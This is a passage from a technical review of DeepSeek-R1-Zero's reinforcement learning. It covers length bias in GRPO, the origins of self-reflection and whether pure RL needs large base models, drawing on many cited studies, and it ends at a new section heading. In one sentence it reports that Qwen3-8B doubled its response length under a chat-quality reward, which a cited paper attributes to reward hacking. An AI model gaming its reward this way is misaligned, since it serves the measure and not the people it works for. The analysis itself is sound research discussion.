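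| Response | 1,000 tokens long | 10,000 tokens long |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +0.173 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.058 |

Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by response length pushes the model toward longer responses when it is wrong, because each token of a long error gets a smaller penalty. The division also favors short responses among correct ones, since their tokens get the strongest reinforcement.

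*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) plays down the effect in GRPO because right and wrong responses contribute about equally to each update. If half of the right responses and half of the wrong ones in the same group of responses are short, the 2 short right responses contribute 2 × 1.73 = 3.46 per token and the 6 short wrong ones contribute about −3.46. These contributions cancel out, as do those of the long responses. Dividing by length can therefore make wrong answers longer only if they read differently from right ones, so that the model can learn to stop later in one case than in the other. That condition is easy to meet, since a model that is stuck writes differently from one that is making progress.

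### Liu and colleagues' correction

Liu and colleagues tested their argument with Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), a corrected version of GRPO that removes the divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of the rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on MATH questions with each version.

Responses grew under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. With ordinary GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented most of this later growth. It also made wrong answers on five benchmarks much shorter, while accuracy stayed similar. The same contrast appeared in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had received extra training on mathematical text.

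The early growth under Dr. GRPO supports DeepSeek's explanation, because it happened without the division by length. The later growth under GRPO supports Liu and colleagues' explanation. But their experiment changed two things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the division by length alone. The correction also makes the updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a review of these algorithms.

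Switching to PPO doesn't necessarily avoid the bias. PPO's formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked do. They suspect the division came from pre-training code, which packs text into blocks of equal length, so dividing by block length weights every token equally. In reinforcement learning, responses differ in length, so the same division weights their tokens unequally. Two of the five implementations belong to projects that had reproduced R1-Zero's growth in response length with PPO, so those reproductions don't rule out the bias as a cause.

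### Did R1-Zero's training code have this bias?

The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by response length. Taken literally, it gives every token the full advantage of its response, so it lacks the bias that Liu and colleagues describe.

The printed formula may be shorthand for the one in *DeepSeekMath*. DeepSeek refers readers to that paper for the algorithm and doesn't mention changing the average. The formula as printed also uses one probability ratio for the whole response, which would be hard to work with. If every token in a 10,000-token response became 0.1% more likely, the whole response would become about 22,000 times as likely, far beyond even R1's loose clipping limit.

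On the other hand, DeepSeek says Peiyi Wang and Runxin Xu refined GRPO after Junxiao Song's first version, but doesn't describe the refinements. Its training software also packs responses into chunks of fixed length. Averaging over a chunk would treat long and short responses alike, but the software could just as well track each response and divide by its length. Only the training code would show whether DeepSeek divided by response length.

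R1-Zero's responses provide some indirect evidence that dividing by response length was not the main cause of the growth. The division favours short right answers and long wrong ones, so if it were the main cause, wrong answers should have grown faster than right ones. Instead, both grew about eightfold. Wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as right ones in the base model and 1.65 times as long in R1-Zero. R1-Zero was also getting fewer questions wrong by the end, and those were presumably harder on average, which should have raised the ratio even without any bias.

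This is evidence against the division as the main cause, but it doesn't rule it out, because a habit of writing longer wrong answers could spread to right ones, and the comparison leaves out responses that hit the length limit. The most likely explanation is that reward drove most of the growth before step 8,200 and the new limit caused the jump, with length bias perhaps adding to both.

*R²PO* (2026) reports a result closer to what the bias predicts, on a much smaller scale. After 100 steps of ordinary GRPO, wrong answers to 100 GSM8K questions grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while right answers stayed at 212. A 14-token increase after so little training could easily be chance.

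### The KL penalty in PPO

PPO adds up KL penalties over a response, and DeepSeek suspects that this discourages length. The total could become large. With R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001, if divergence averaged 0.1 per token, a 1,000-token response would lose 0.1 and a 10,000-token response would lose 1, as much as the reward for a right answer. Under GRPO, the penalties don't reduce a long right answer's advantage.

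At most, this explains why nothing limited the growth, but it doesn't explain why longer responses became more common. DeepSeek's published comparison of the two algorithms reports accuracy but not length. Liu and colleagues left the KL term out of all their experiments, and the choice between GRPO and Dr. GRPO still made a large difference to length.

### When length follows a different course

GRPO doesn't always make responses longer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses under ordinary GRPO shrank almost to nothing. The model learned to answer questions about sound recordings with hardly any reasoning, because this earned the reward. R1-Zero's competition problems are much harder to answer with so little reasoning.

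Responses can also grow longer because the reward favours long answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on a reward for chat quality instead of checkable answers. With ordinary GRPO, its average response on a chat benchmark doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. Training with a reward rescaled to account for length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 and left the average length almost unchanged, at 1,178 tokens. R1-Zero avoided this particular cause of growth because it had no neural reward model that favoured long answers.

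Longer responses alone are also poor evidence of better reasoning. In DeepSeek's early experiments with 7- and 16-billion-parameter models, responses grew longer too, but the models tended to repeat themselves and made no meaningful progress on AIME.

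## Did reinforcement learning create self-reflection?

R1-Zero often stops partway through a solution to check a step or start again, although its prompt doesn't tell it to and its reward doesn't directly depend on it. DeepSeek calls this self-reflection and says it emerged through reinforcement learning. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the base model already reflected occasionally and that training made it do so more often.

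### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's best-known example is an algebra problem. For a number a greater than 1, the model has to find the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x.

It squares both sides twice and correctly obtains

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0.

After a cut in the printed text, the response continues: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The model then returns to the original equation and squares both sides again. The excerpt in *DeepSeek-R1* ends there, before the model gives an answer.

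The problem does contain a trap, because squaring both sides introduced false solutions. The last equation factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0, and only one of its four solutions, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, also satisfies the original equation. That solution is the right answer, but a careless solver would add up all four and answer zero.

R1-Zero may have stopped because it noticed the trap, but the excerpt doesn't show this. The printed steps before the "aha" are correct, and those after it repeat them. The excerpt shows the model starting again, but not finding or fixing an error. DeepSeek's caption, which says the model "learns to rethink using an anthropomorphic tone", is partly about style.

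### Ten words

DeepSeek also counted how often the model used words that signal reflection. Three experts each suggested words, and DeepSeek merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold from the start of training.

DeepSeek doesn't say whether it counted the ten reflective words per response or per token. This matters because R1-Zero's responses to MATH questions were about eight times as long as the base model's. Suppose a base-model response of 150 tokens uses these words once, and an R1-Zero response of 1,200 tokens uses them six times. The count per response has risen sixfold, but their frequency has fallen from one in 150 tokens to one in 200.

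If DeepSeek counted these words per token rather than per response, a response that grew eightfold would contain 40 to 56 times as many of them. That would be a huge increase for a list that includes "but", so a count per response seems more likely.

A rise per response still matters, since a solution with six checks has been checked more than a solution with one. But it would then be largely the same finding as the growth in length, not separate evidence of a new way of reasoning.

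The list is also a crude measure of reflection. "But" and "however" are common in all kinds of prose, and "evaluate" is a standard instruction in mathematics. "Let me try another way" is reflective but contains none of the ten words. Even when "check" refers to real checking, it counts the same whether the model catches an error, confirms a correct step or misses a mistake.

### The late arrival of "wait"

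The graph for "wait" is harder to explain by response length alone. The word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Responses grew steadily for most of that time, and the count of a word used at a constant rate would have grown steadily with them, so the model's wording must have changed.

DeepSeek infers that R1-Zero learned different forms of reflection at different stages, but the model may only have changed its vocabulary. The total count for all ten words rose gradually, even while "wait" was still rare, so other words must account for the early rise. The model could have switched from "let's check" to "wait" without changing what it did next.

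The spikes also came close to step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit. A higher limit would favour responses that abandon a long attempt and start again, and "wait" is a natural way to introduce a restart. But the new limit can't have started the spikes if they began before step 8,200. DeepSeek says only that they came "after step 8000", which could be before or after the change.

A word's use could also spike without a sudden discovery. If R1-Zero used the same loose clipping as R1, each rollout could make a useful token up to 11 times as likely before clipping removed the incentive to raise it further. A word with a probability of 0.01% could in principle reach 13% in three rollouts, or 48 training steps. With the usual clipping range, the same rise would take about 40 rollouts, or 640 steps.

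### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

The main objection to DeepSeek's account comes from Liu and colleagues, who ran R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's prompt. Earlier critics had found reflective phrases in the base models that other groups used to imitate R1-Zero, but they had not tested DeepSeek-V3-Base.

V3-Base's responses also contain self-reflection. One response, to a question about Pascal's triangle, includes "awkward silence", written like a stage direction, followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It then gives a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. Another response concludes that an equation has no valid solution, then goes back over the work to look for an error. A third contains "Aha!", which introduces a new idea rather than correcting an old one.

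Liu and colleagues used two methods to detect reflection. The first searched responses for 15 expressions, such as "recheck", "reconsider" and "think again". They left out "wait", the word at the centre of DeepSeek's "aha moment", because it produced too many false alarms. For the second, they used the language model GPT-4o-mini to classify each response as showing reflection or not, regardless of whether it contained those expressions.

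Both methods can mistake ordinary search for self-reflection. The keyword search flagged a response that only tried one value after another, because it contained "check again". GPT-4o-mini flagged a response that found 496 was not a multiple of 3 and moved on to 492. Combining the two methods filters out many of these errors.

Using the combined method, Liu and colleagues found what they call "a decent amount" of reflection in V3-Base. They counted a question if any of its eight responses contained reflection, which makes rare reflection look more common, much as pass@k does for rare correct answers. If 2% of responses contained reflection, about 15% of questions would count. The result is good evidence that reflection existed before reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that reflection was frequent.

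*From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that a pre-trained model reflected without prompting in only about 0.6% of cases on MATH-500. But the model's internal activations differed between reflective and non-reflective text, so pre-training had apparently taught it to distinguish the two.

Even if only 0.6% of responses contained self-reflection, reinforcement learning would have examples to reinforce, about three among the 512 responses R1-Zero trained on at each step. The reward would strengthen self-reflection most on hard questions where a reflective response is the only correct one among the 16 sampled.

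Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a word like "wait" could become more common just because it appears alongside useful reasoning, even if the word itself has no effect.

### Where did the base model pick it up?

The reflection in V3-Base must come from pre-training. Some web pages in the training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek accepts that V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally include such answers in the "cooldown", the last phase of pre-training.

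The most worrying source would be o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was built to reason at length before answering. If V3-Base's training data had included o1's reasoning, reinforcement learning might only have brought out behavior that V3-Base had already learned from o1. This is unlikely, because DeepSeek gives V3-Base's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, and OpenAI released the first version of o1 that September, with its raw chain of thought hidden from users.

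Answers from earlier OpenAI models are a less likely source of the habit, because those models rarely reflected or backtracked. V3-Base could have learned some mathematics and a step-by-step layout from those answers. They could also have included some examples of correction, such as saved chats in which a user objects and the chatbot revises its answer.

People write plenty of reflective text too, in forum threads, lecture transcripts and informal solutions. The phrase "awkward silence" sounds more like it came from one of these, or from fiction, than from a chatbot. Even if such text is a small share of the web, a small share of 14.8 trillion tokens is a lot.

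### A control from before o1

To test whether R1-Zero's results could be explained by text from reasoning models in its base model's training data, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning alone to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba released before o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%.

On AIME 2024, DeepSeek's version solved nearly 7 of the 30 questions on an average attempt, and the instruct version solved between 2 and 3. This difference is good evidence that pure RL can improve a model's accuracy without any text from o1. It doesn't rule out a contribution from older OpenAI models, whose answers were already common on the web when Alibaba trained Qwen2-Math.

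The Qwen2-Math control provides much less evidence about reflection, because a model can score higher by making fewer arithmetic slips or picking better methods, without going back over its work. DeepSeek's analysis of reflective words covers R1-Zero. Comparing how often the Qwen2-Math model reflected before and after training would provide evidence about the origin of reflection.

### How existing habits affect the gains

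If reinforcement learning mainly amplifies habits that a base model already has, models with better habits should gain more from it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, received the same reinforcement learning: 250 steps of PPO. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

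Gandhi and colleagues then looked for four habits in the models' responses:

- *Verification* means checking a result.
- *Backtracking* means dropping an approach that isn't working.
- *Subgoal setting* means splitting the problem into steps.
- *Backward chaining* means working back from the target.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors much more often than Llama. During training, Qwen verified and backtracked more as its scores rose. Llama did little of either throughout.

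This comparison alone can't show that the habits caused Qwen's larger gains, because the two models differ in many other ways. So Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's habits before reinforcement learning and kept the rest of the training the same. In some versions, they fine-tuned it on a small set of Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In others, they continued its pre-training on mathematical web text.

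| What Llama trained on first | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Solutions with an empty chain of thought | About 30–35% |
| Solutions with placeholder tokens as long as real reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Solutions showing all four habits | As good as Qwen or better |
| Wrong solutions showing all four habits | Same as with correct solutions |
| Mathematical text rich in the habits | About as good as Qwen |
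| Mathematical text with few of the habits | Little improvement |

The wrong solutions are the most informative case because Llama can't have learned right answers from them. The improvement must have come from the way they were written. Length can't explain it either, since the placeholder tokens gave the model just as much text with no reasoning in it.

The comparison of web texts is well controlled too. Each set had 8.3 million tokens, and a larger Qwen model rewrote both into the same format. The sets could still differ in other ways, because pages where people check their work may cover different mathematics from pages where they don't.

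These experiments are strong evidence that existing habits can affect how much a small model improves at Countdown. Trying combinations and dropping the bad ones works particularly well in this game, so backtracking may matter less elsewhere. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful habits to vary by task. Even in Countdown, when they primed Llama with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened the other two.

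Qwen's training also shows that counting reflective words can mislead. Early in training, Qwen would write that a result was too high before trying another combination. Later, it often tried the next combination without comment. It was still searching for the answer and rejecting failures, but someone counting reflective words would have concluded that it was reflecting less.

The findings fit R1-Zero well. V3-Base already showed some reflection, which the reward could strengthen, and R1-Zero ended up showing more. The findings don't rule out that reinforcement learning could produce reflection in a model that has none, because a model can also arrive at a new behaviour by chance during training. But since V3-Base already showed some reflection, we can't use R1-Zero to estimate how often that happens.

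### Does reflection make the answers better?

DeepSeek says that reflection substantially boosts R1-Zero's performance in mathematics and programming. Liu and colleagues tested this on the finished model. They took the MATH questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts and sampled 100 new responses to each. On nearly half of these questions, responses with reflection were no more accurate than responses without it.

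This result is weaker than it sounds, because reflective responses did better on only slightly more than half of the questions. R1-Zero solves nearly all MATH problems, so on many of the remaining questions, reflective and non-reflective responses may both have been right almost every time.

Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of the question's difficulty, but a model may also reflect more when a particular attempt is going badly. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts go smoothly, without reflection, and 90% of them are right. The other 50 run into trouble, and the model reflects in all of them. If reflection raises their accuracy from 50% to 90%, it adds 20 correct answers, but the two groups end up equally accurate, so comparing them shows no benefit from reflection.

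*ReflCtrl* (2025) found a similar problem in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs. Responses with a larger share of reflective steps were less accurate, but harder questions also led to more reflection, so difficulty may explain the lower accuracy. Reflective steps took up 23.2% of the reasoning tokens on GSM8K and 35.9% on MATH-500, so it would be useful to know whether they improve accuracy enough to justify the extra tokens.

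*ReflCtrl* changes the amount of reflection directly. It compares the model's internal activations during reflective and other steps to find a direction that separates them. Pushing the activations one way or the other along this direction while the model writes increases or decreases how much it reflects on the same question. This tests cause and effect better than sorting finished responses does, provided that the push changes only reflection and not the rest of the model's reasoning.

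A simpler experiment with R1-Zero's public weights would be to stop a response partway and continue it many times from the same point, adding "wait" in half of the continuations. Both halves would then share the same question and earlier mistakes.

Reflection might also be more useful during training than in the final response. Liu and colleagues allow for this possibility, because when a model tries more approaches, training has more to select from. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports a related result from supervised fine-tuning, using chains of thought that were cut off after different numbers of candidate answers to vary the amount of reflection. For the same total number of tokens, training on fewer questions with more reflection worked better than training on more questions with less. The paper suggests that reflective examples expose a model to more ways of solving a problem and so improve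 its first answer, rather than just teaching it to correct a wrong one.

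## Does pure reinforcement learning need a large base model?

DeepSeek concluded that pure reinforcement learning (RL) does need a large base model. Before R1-Zero, the company tried pure RL on a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Their responses grew longer but tended to be repetitive, and neither model made meaningful progress on AIME. DeepSeek then moved to a 32-billion-parameter dense model, a 230-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and finally V3-Base, and all three improved substantially. *DeepSeek-R1* infers that pure RL depends heavily on "the underlying model capacity" and advises researchers who want to test the method to use sufficiently large models.

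If DeepSeek is right, most academic experiments with pure RL use models too small for it to work properly, and a failure at 7 billion parameters is weak evidence against the method. But other groups have since made pure RL work on many small models, which suggests that size only partly explains such failures.

### What changed between DeepSeek's runs

DeepSeek gives no training curves, settings or scores for the two failures, and it doesn't name the models. It writes that they failed "consistently", which suggests several runs, but not how many. The table lists every model that DeepSeek reports training with pure RL and testing on AIME.

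| Base model | Design | Active parameters | Pre-training | Result on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, 7B | Dense | 7B | Not stated | No meaningful gain |
| Unnamed, 16B | MoE | Not stated | Not stated | No meaningful gain |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | Dense | 7B | Alibaba, specialised in mathematics | 22.3% after training |
| Qwen, 32B | Dense | 32B | Alibaba, general | Substantial gain |
| DeepSeek, 230B | MoE | Not stated | DeepSeek, details not stated | Substantial gain, no score |
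| V3-Base, 671B | MoE | 37B | DeepSeek, 14.8 trillion tokens with much mathematics and code | From 15.6% to 77.9% |

Qwen2-Math-7B complicates DeepSeek's conclusion because it is the same size as the dense model that failed. The obvious difference is its mathematical pre-training, although DeepSeek may also have trained it with a better recipe.

The failed 16-billion-parameter model may have done less computation per token than the failed 7-billion-parameter one. DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on a 16-billion-parameter model that activates only 2.4 billion parameters per token. If the failed model had the same design, it did about a third as much computation per token as the 7-billion-parameter model.

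DeepSeek also moved to larger models as it gained experience. The failures date from what it calls the initial phase of development, when it may not yet have settled on its questions, rewards or unusually wide clipping range. DeepSeek doesn't report retraining either failed model with the final recipe.

The choice of test also matters, because AIME is so hard that a weak model can improve a great deal at mathematics and still score close to zero.

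### One simple recipe on ten base models

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied pure RL to ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model with GRPO on about 8,000 questions from GSM8K and MATH, rewarding only correct final answers. In each round, the model generated 8 responses of up to 8,192 tokens to each of 1,024 questions. A run of about 100 rounds therefore produced roughly 800,000 responses, about 15% as many as R1-Zero generated.

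All ten models improved. The table shows the five with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one larger model. "Average" covers six mathematics benchmarks, and the AIME 2024 scores are averaged over 32 attempts at each question.

| Base model | Questions | Average before | Average after | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Easy | 5.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | 10.6 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
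| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Easy | 11.3 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard | 40.3 | 55.2 | 0.3 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard | 37.2 | 59.5 | 8.6 | 24.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Hard | 27.6 | 49.6 | 0.5 | 13.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B doubled its average score, but its AIME score did not change. DeepSeek-Math-7B, an earlier mathematics model from DeepSeek, more than doubled its average but gained less than a point on AIME. Anyone using AIME as the main validation set, as DeepSeek did, would have considered both runs failures. DeepSeek's two small models may also have been learning, but not enough to show on AIME.

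Some of these gains come from learning to answer in the right form and then stop. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 39.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K, but *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on its own small model, gives the base Llama model 48.5% when the prompt includes eight worked examples. Better prompting therefore accounts for perhaps 9 of the 40 points, and the rest looks like real improvement. The AIME gains are less certain because Zeng and colleagues report 0.3% for the base Qwen2.5-7B, while Xiaomi reports 10.1%. If Xiaomi's figure is the fairer baseline, the gain shrinks from 15 points to about 5.

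The models also differed in whether training changed how they reasoned. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o look for habits such as checking results and going through cases one by one. Both habits became three to four times as common in Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, but stayed roughly the same in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, which already had them. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50% of responses. Small models can therefore show the kind of change that made R1-Zero famous, though the models that show it most clearly don't necessarily score highest.

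Parameter count isn't enough to predict how well a model performs after reinforcement learning. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, final AIME scores ranged from 0.2% to 24.0%. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 4.2%, ahead of Llama and Mistral models about five times larger. The comparison at 7 and 8 billion parameters isn't perfectly controlled, because the weaker models trained on easier questions and some had simpler prompts.

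### Changing the text and keeping the size

The Qwen and Llama families differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) got closer to an answer by changing a Llama model's training text.

They first applied the same reinforcement learning to Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, using GRPO on about 8,000 MATH questions with 16 responses per question and a limit of 4,096 tokens. Qwen improved across the benchmarks, and its correct responses grew steadily longer. Llama barely improved and got worse on GSM8K. It would give a boxed answer immediately, then repeat itself until it reached the token limit. This closely resembles DeepSeek's description of its own failures.

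Wang and colleagues then gave Llama extra pre-training, which they call *mid-training*, before repeating the reinforcement learning. Each version read 20 billion tokens, but from different collections of text:

- MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of mathematical web pages, led to large gains from reinforcement learning.
- FineMath-4plus, another such collection, led to only small gains, and the model again repeated itself up to the limit.
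- Adding long worked solutions with checking and backtracking to the web pages raised the scores further, but made training unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and jumps in length.

The model had the same number of parameters each time, but it learned with one collection of mathematical text and collapsed in the same way as before with another. Someone who saw only the collapsed run could easily have concluded that 3 billion parameters were too few.

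In a larger version of the experiment, Llama models were trained on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text and then another 20 billion that included worked solutions. After reinforcement learning, they performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size. This agrees with Gandhi and colleagues' finding that Llama matched Qwen in the Countdown game after training on text rich in checking and backtracking.

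The extra text doesn't always raise a base model's ordinary benchmark scores, even when it helps the later reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues warn that those scores can fail to reflect what makes a model trainable. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that pass@k is a better guide. It applies reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved early in a model's pre-training and finds that a checkpoint with higher pass@k also tends to have higher pass@k afterward. This is partly to be expected, since a model that starts ahead will usually finish ahead. But pass@k is still useful, because a model must produce some right answers before reinforcement learning can reward them.

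### Xiaomi's 7-billion-parameter model

Xiaomi took pre-training for reasoning much further with MiMo-7B. It wrote its own software to extract text from web pages, because standard tools often lost the equations and code. In the second of three pre-training stages, it raised mathematics and code to about 70% of the text. In the third, about 10% of the text was machine-written answers to mathematics, coding and creative-writing requests. Pre-training used about 25 trillion tokens in total, compared with 14.8 trillion for V3-Base.

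MiMo's base model scored 32.9% on AIME 2024, while Xiaomi measured 10.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Its pass@k was also higher than that of a 32-billion-parameter base model at every k tested. Xiaomi then trained the MiMo base model with pure RL on 130,000 mathematics and programming problems to produce MiMo-7B-RL-Zero. Xiaomi reports that this model outperformed a 32-billion-parameter base model that had also been trained with RL, in mathematics and code.

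Xiaomi's RL-Zero model is the clearest counterexample to the idea that pure RL needs a large model, although "pure" is a generous description. Xiaomi used no supervised fine-tuning between the base model and RL-Zero, but the base model's pre-training text included solutions to mathematics and coding problems written by advanced reasoning models. By contrast, DeepSeek says it used no synthetic data for V3-Base.

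The benchmark scores are consistent with MiMo having learned to reason at length. With worked examples in the prompt, its base model scored lower than Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K (75.2% against 80.2%) and MATH (37.4% against 44.3%). On AIME, with no examples, it scored three times as high as Qwen. One explanation is that the examples led it to write short solutions, while on AIME it could reason at length. MiMo shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can be an excellent starting point for reinforcement learning, but larger models may have helped to make it one.

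### Failures that come from the recipe

Repetitive and increasingly long outputs are poor evidence that a model is too small, because a bad training recipe can also cause them in a model that is able to learn.

Mistral-7B improved when Zeng and colleagues trained it on easy questions, but when they trained it on MATH questions of levels 3 to 5, its responses grew much longer and its accuracy didn't improve. It hardly ever earned a reward on those questions, so it had little to learn from. If DeepSeek trained its small models on competition problems like those it used for R1-Zero, they may have failed for the same reason.

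A strict format rule did similar damage. When Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any response without a boxed answer, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly lengthened and training collapsed. The same model improved when they rewarded only correctness. Mistral-Small-24B also became unstable when trained with only 1 or 4 responses per question, and it did better with 32 than with 8.

*Ring-Zero* found comparable failures in a much larger model, with 104 billion parameters. When the format reward didn't require the model to stop after its answer, it added endless garbled text, so responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. The second problem was that the separate programs used to generate responses and to train on them computed slightly different probabilities for the same token. With a standard GRPO-style ratio, these small errors built up until training collapsed within about 800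 steps. With both problems fixed, the model trained stably and reached 71.7% on AIME 2024.

If the developers had stopped after those failures, they might have concluded that 104 billion parameters were too few. DeepSeek's reports don't rule out a similar mistake about its two small models. Instability could be especially relevant to the 16-billion-parameter model, because DeepSeek may have trained it before working on how to stabilise mixture-of-experts training.

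### How much size still matters

Size does make a difference when the model family and recipe stay the same. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 base models with PPO and a reward for correct answers only. They used about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning questions, far more than Zeng and colleagues did. Both groups trained Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes, so their AIME 2024 scores can be compared.

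| Qwen2.5 base model | Zeng and colleagues, 8,000 questions | Hu and colleagues, 129,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 1.5B | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 7B | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| 32B | 27.2 | 48.1 |

Scores rise with size in both columns. The bigger training effort made almost no difference up to 7 billion parameters but added 21 points at 32 billion. This is the best support for DeepSeek's view in any of these experiments, because a larger model seems able to benefit from questions and computation that do little for a smaller one.

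The comparison is rough because the two groups used different algorithms and test settings, and Hu and colleagues gave only the 32-billion-parameter model a final 100 steps on about 13,000 especially hard questions. That model also trained on about 9.8 million responses, nearly twice R1-Zero's total. It ran for 1,200 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, but each step used 128 questions with 64 responses each.

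*Ring-Zero* provides a comparison at much larger sizes. Its developers gave two base models from the same family identical training.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 104 billion | 1 trillion |
| Active parameters | 7.4 billion | 63 billion |
| Training steps | 5,200 | 3,600 |
| AIME 2024 | 71.7% | 89.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 63.5% | 83.3% |

The larger model learned faster and finished well ahead. It also organised its reasoning into steps and checked its work without the extra reward that the smaller model needed to do so. Capacity looks like an advantage, but the smaller model still reached 71.7%, about what DeepSeek first reported for R1-Zero. *Ring-Zero* therefore overstates its result when it concludes that massive capacity is a "fundamental prerequisite" for effective pure RL.

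The smaller model uses about as many parameters per token as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, yet it scores 54 points higher on AIME 2024 than the 7-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues trained. Using few parameters per token therefore doesn't prevent a high score. The difference may come from the smaller model's 104 billion total parameters or from its newer pre-training text.

Smaller experiments with agents that use tools also suggest that a larger base model helps. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), models with 7 billion parameters learned faster, trained more smoothly and reached higher final performance than models with 1.5 or 3 billion under all four reward designs.

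### Why size and pre-training are hard to separate

A larger model and a better-prepared small one may both benefit from reinforcement learning because they solve hard questions more often before training begins, which gives GRPO more successes to reinforce.

The table shows how much this matters, using each base model's success rate on AIME 2024 and groups of 16 responses. It assumes that a model has the same chance of solving every question.

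| Base model | Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 82% |
| V3-Base, 671B | 15.6% | 93% |
| MiMo-7B | 32.9% | 99.8% |

Success rates vary a lot between questions, so the true chances are lower. DeepSeek and Xiaomi may also have used different prompts. Still, on questions this hard, Llama would get no reward from 19 out of 20 groups, while MiMo would nearly always have something to learn from. By this measure, the 7-billion-parameter MiMo had a better starting point than R1-Zero.

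*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) directly tests how much the starting point matters, although with an instruction-tuned model rather than a base model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model showed a target behaviour in 3.9% of its responses and failed to learn it when rewards were rare. After fine-tuning raised the rate to 26.6%, the model learned the behaviour from the same rare rewards. With more frequent rewards, both versions succeeded more than 85% of the time, so either change allowed the model to learn the behaviour without more parameters.

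Size can affect the starting point too. In the same paper, fine-tuning raised the rate to 28.8% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model but only to 8.0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. A bigger model may learn more from its pre-training text, in which case the result depends on size and pre-training together and can't be attributed to either alone.

Differences in pre-training are the best-supported explanation of why pure RL works in some small models and stalls in others, because Wang and colleagues changed the pre-training text while keeping model size fixed. There is also good evidence that size affects how far a model can then improve. A bad RL recipe can ruin a run at any size, which is enough to make DeepSeek's two failures hard to interpret. DeepSeek's advice to use bigger models is sensible for anyone hoping to match R1-Zero on AIME, but the idea that small size caused the failures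 is mostly a guess.

None of these experiments varies model size while keeping the pre-training text fixed and retuning the recipe for each model. Even models in the same family may have been trained on different mixtures of text, and developers rarely publish enough to check. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 would be a good place to start, because its training data is public and there is already a pure RL model built on its 7-billion-parameter version. Researchers would still have to pre-train models of several sizes on the same text, which costs far more than the reinforcement learning.

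## Does distillation beat direct reinforcement learning for smaller models?

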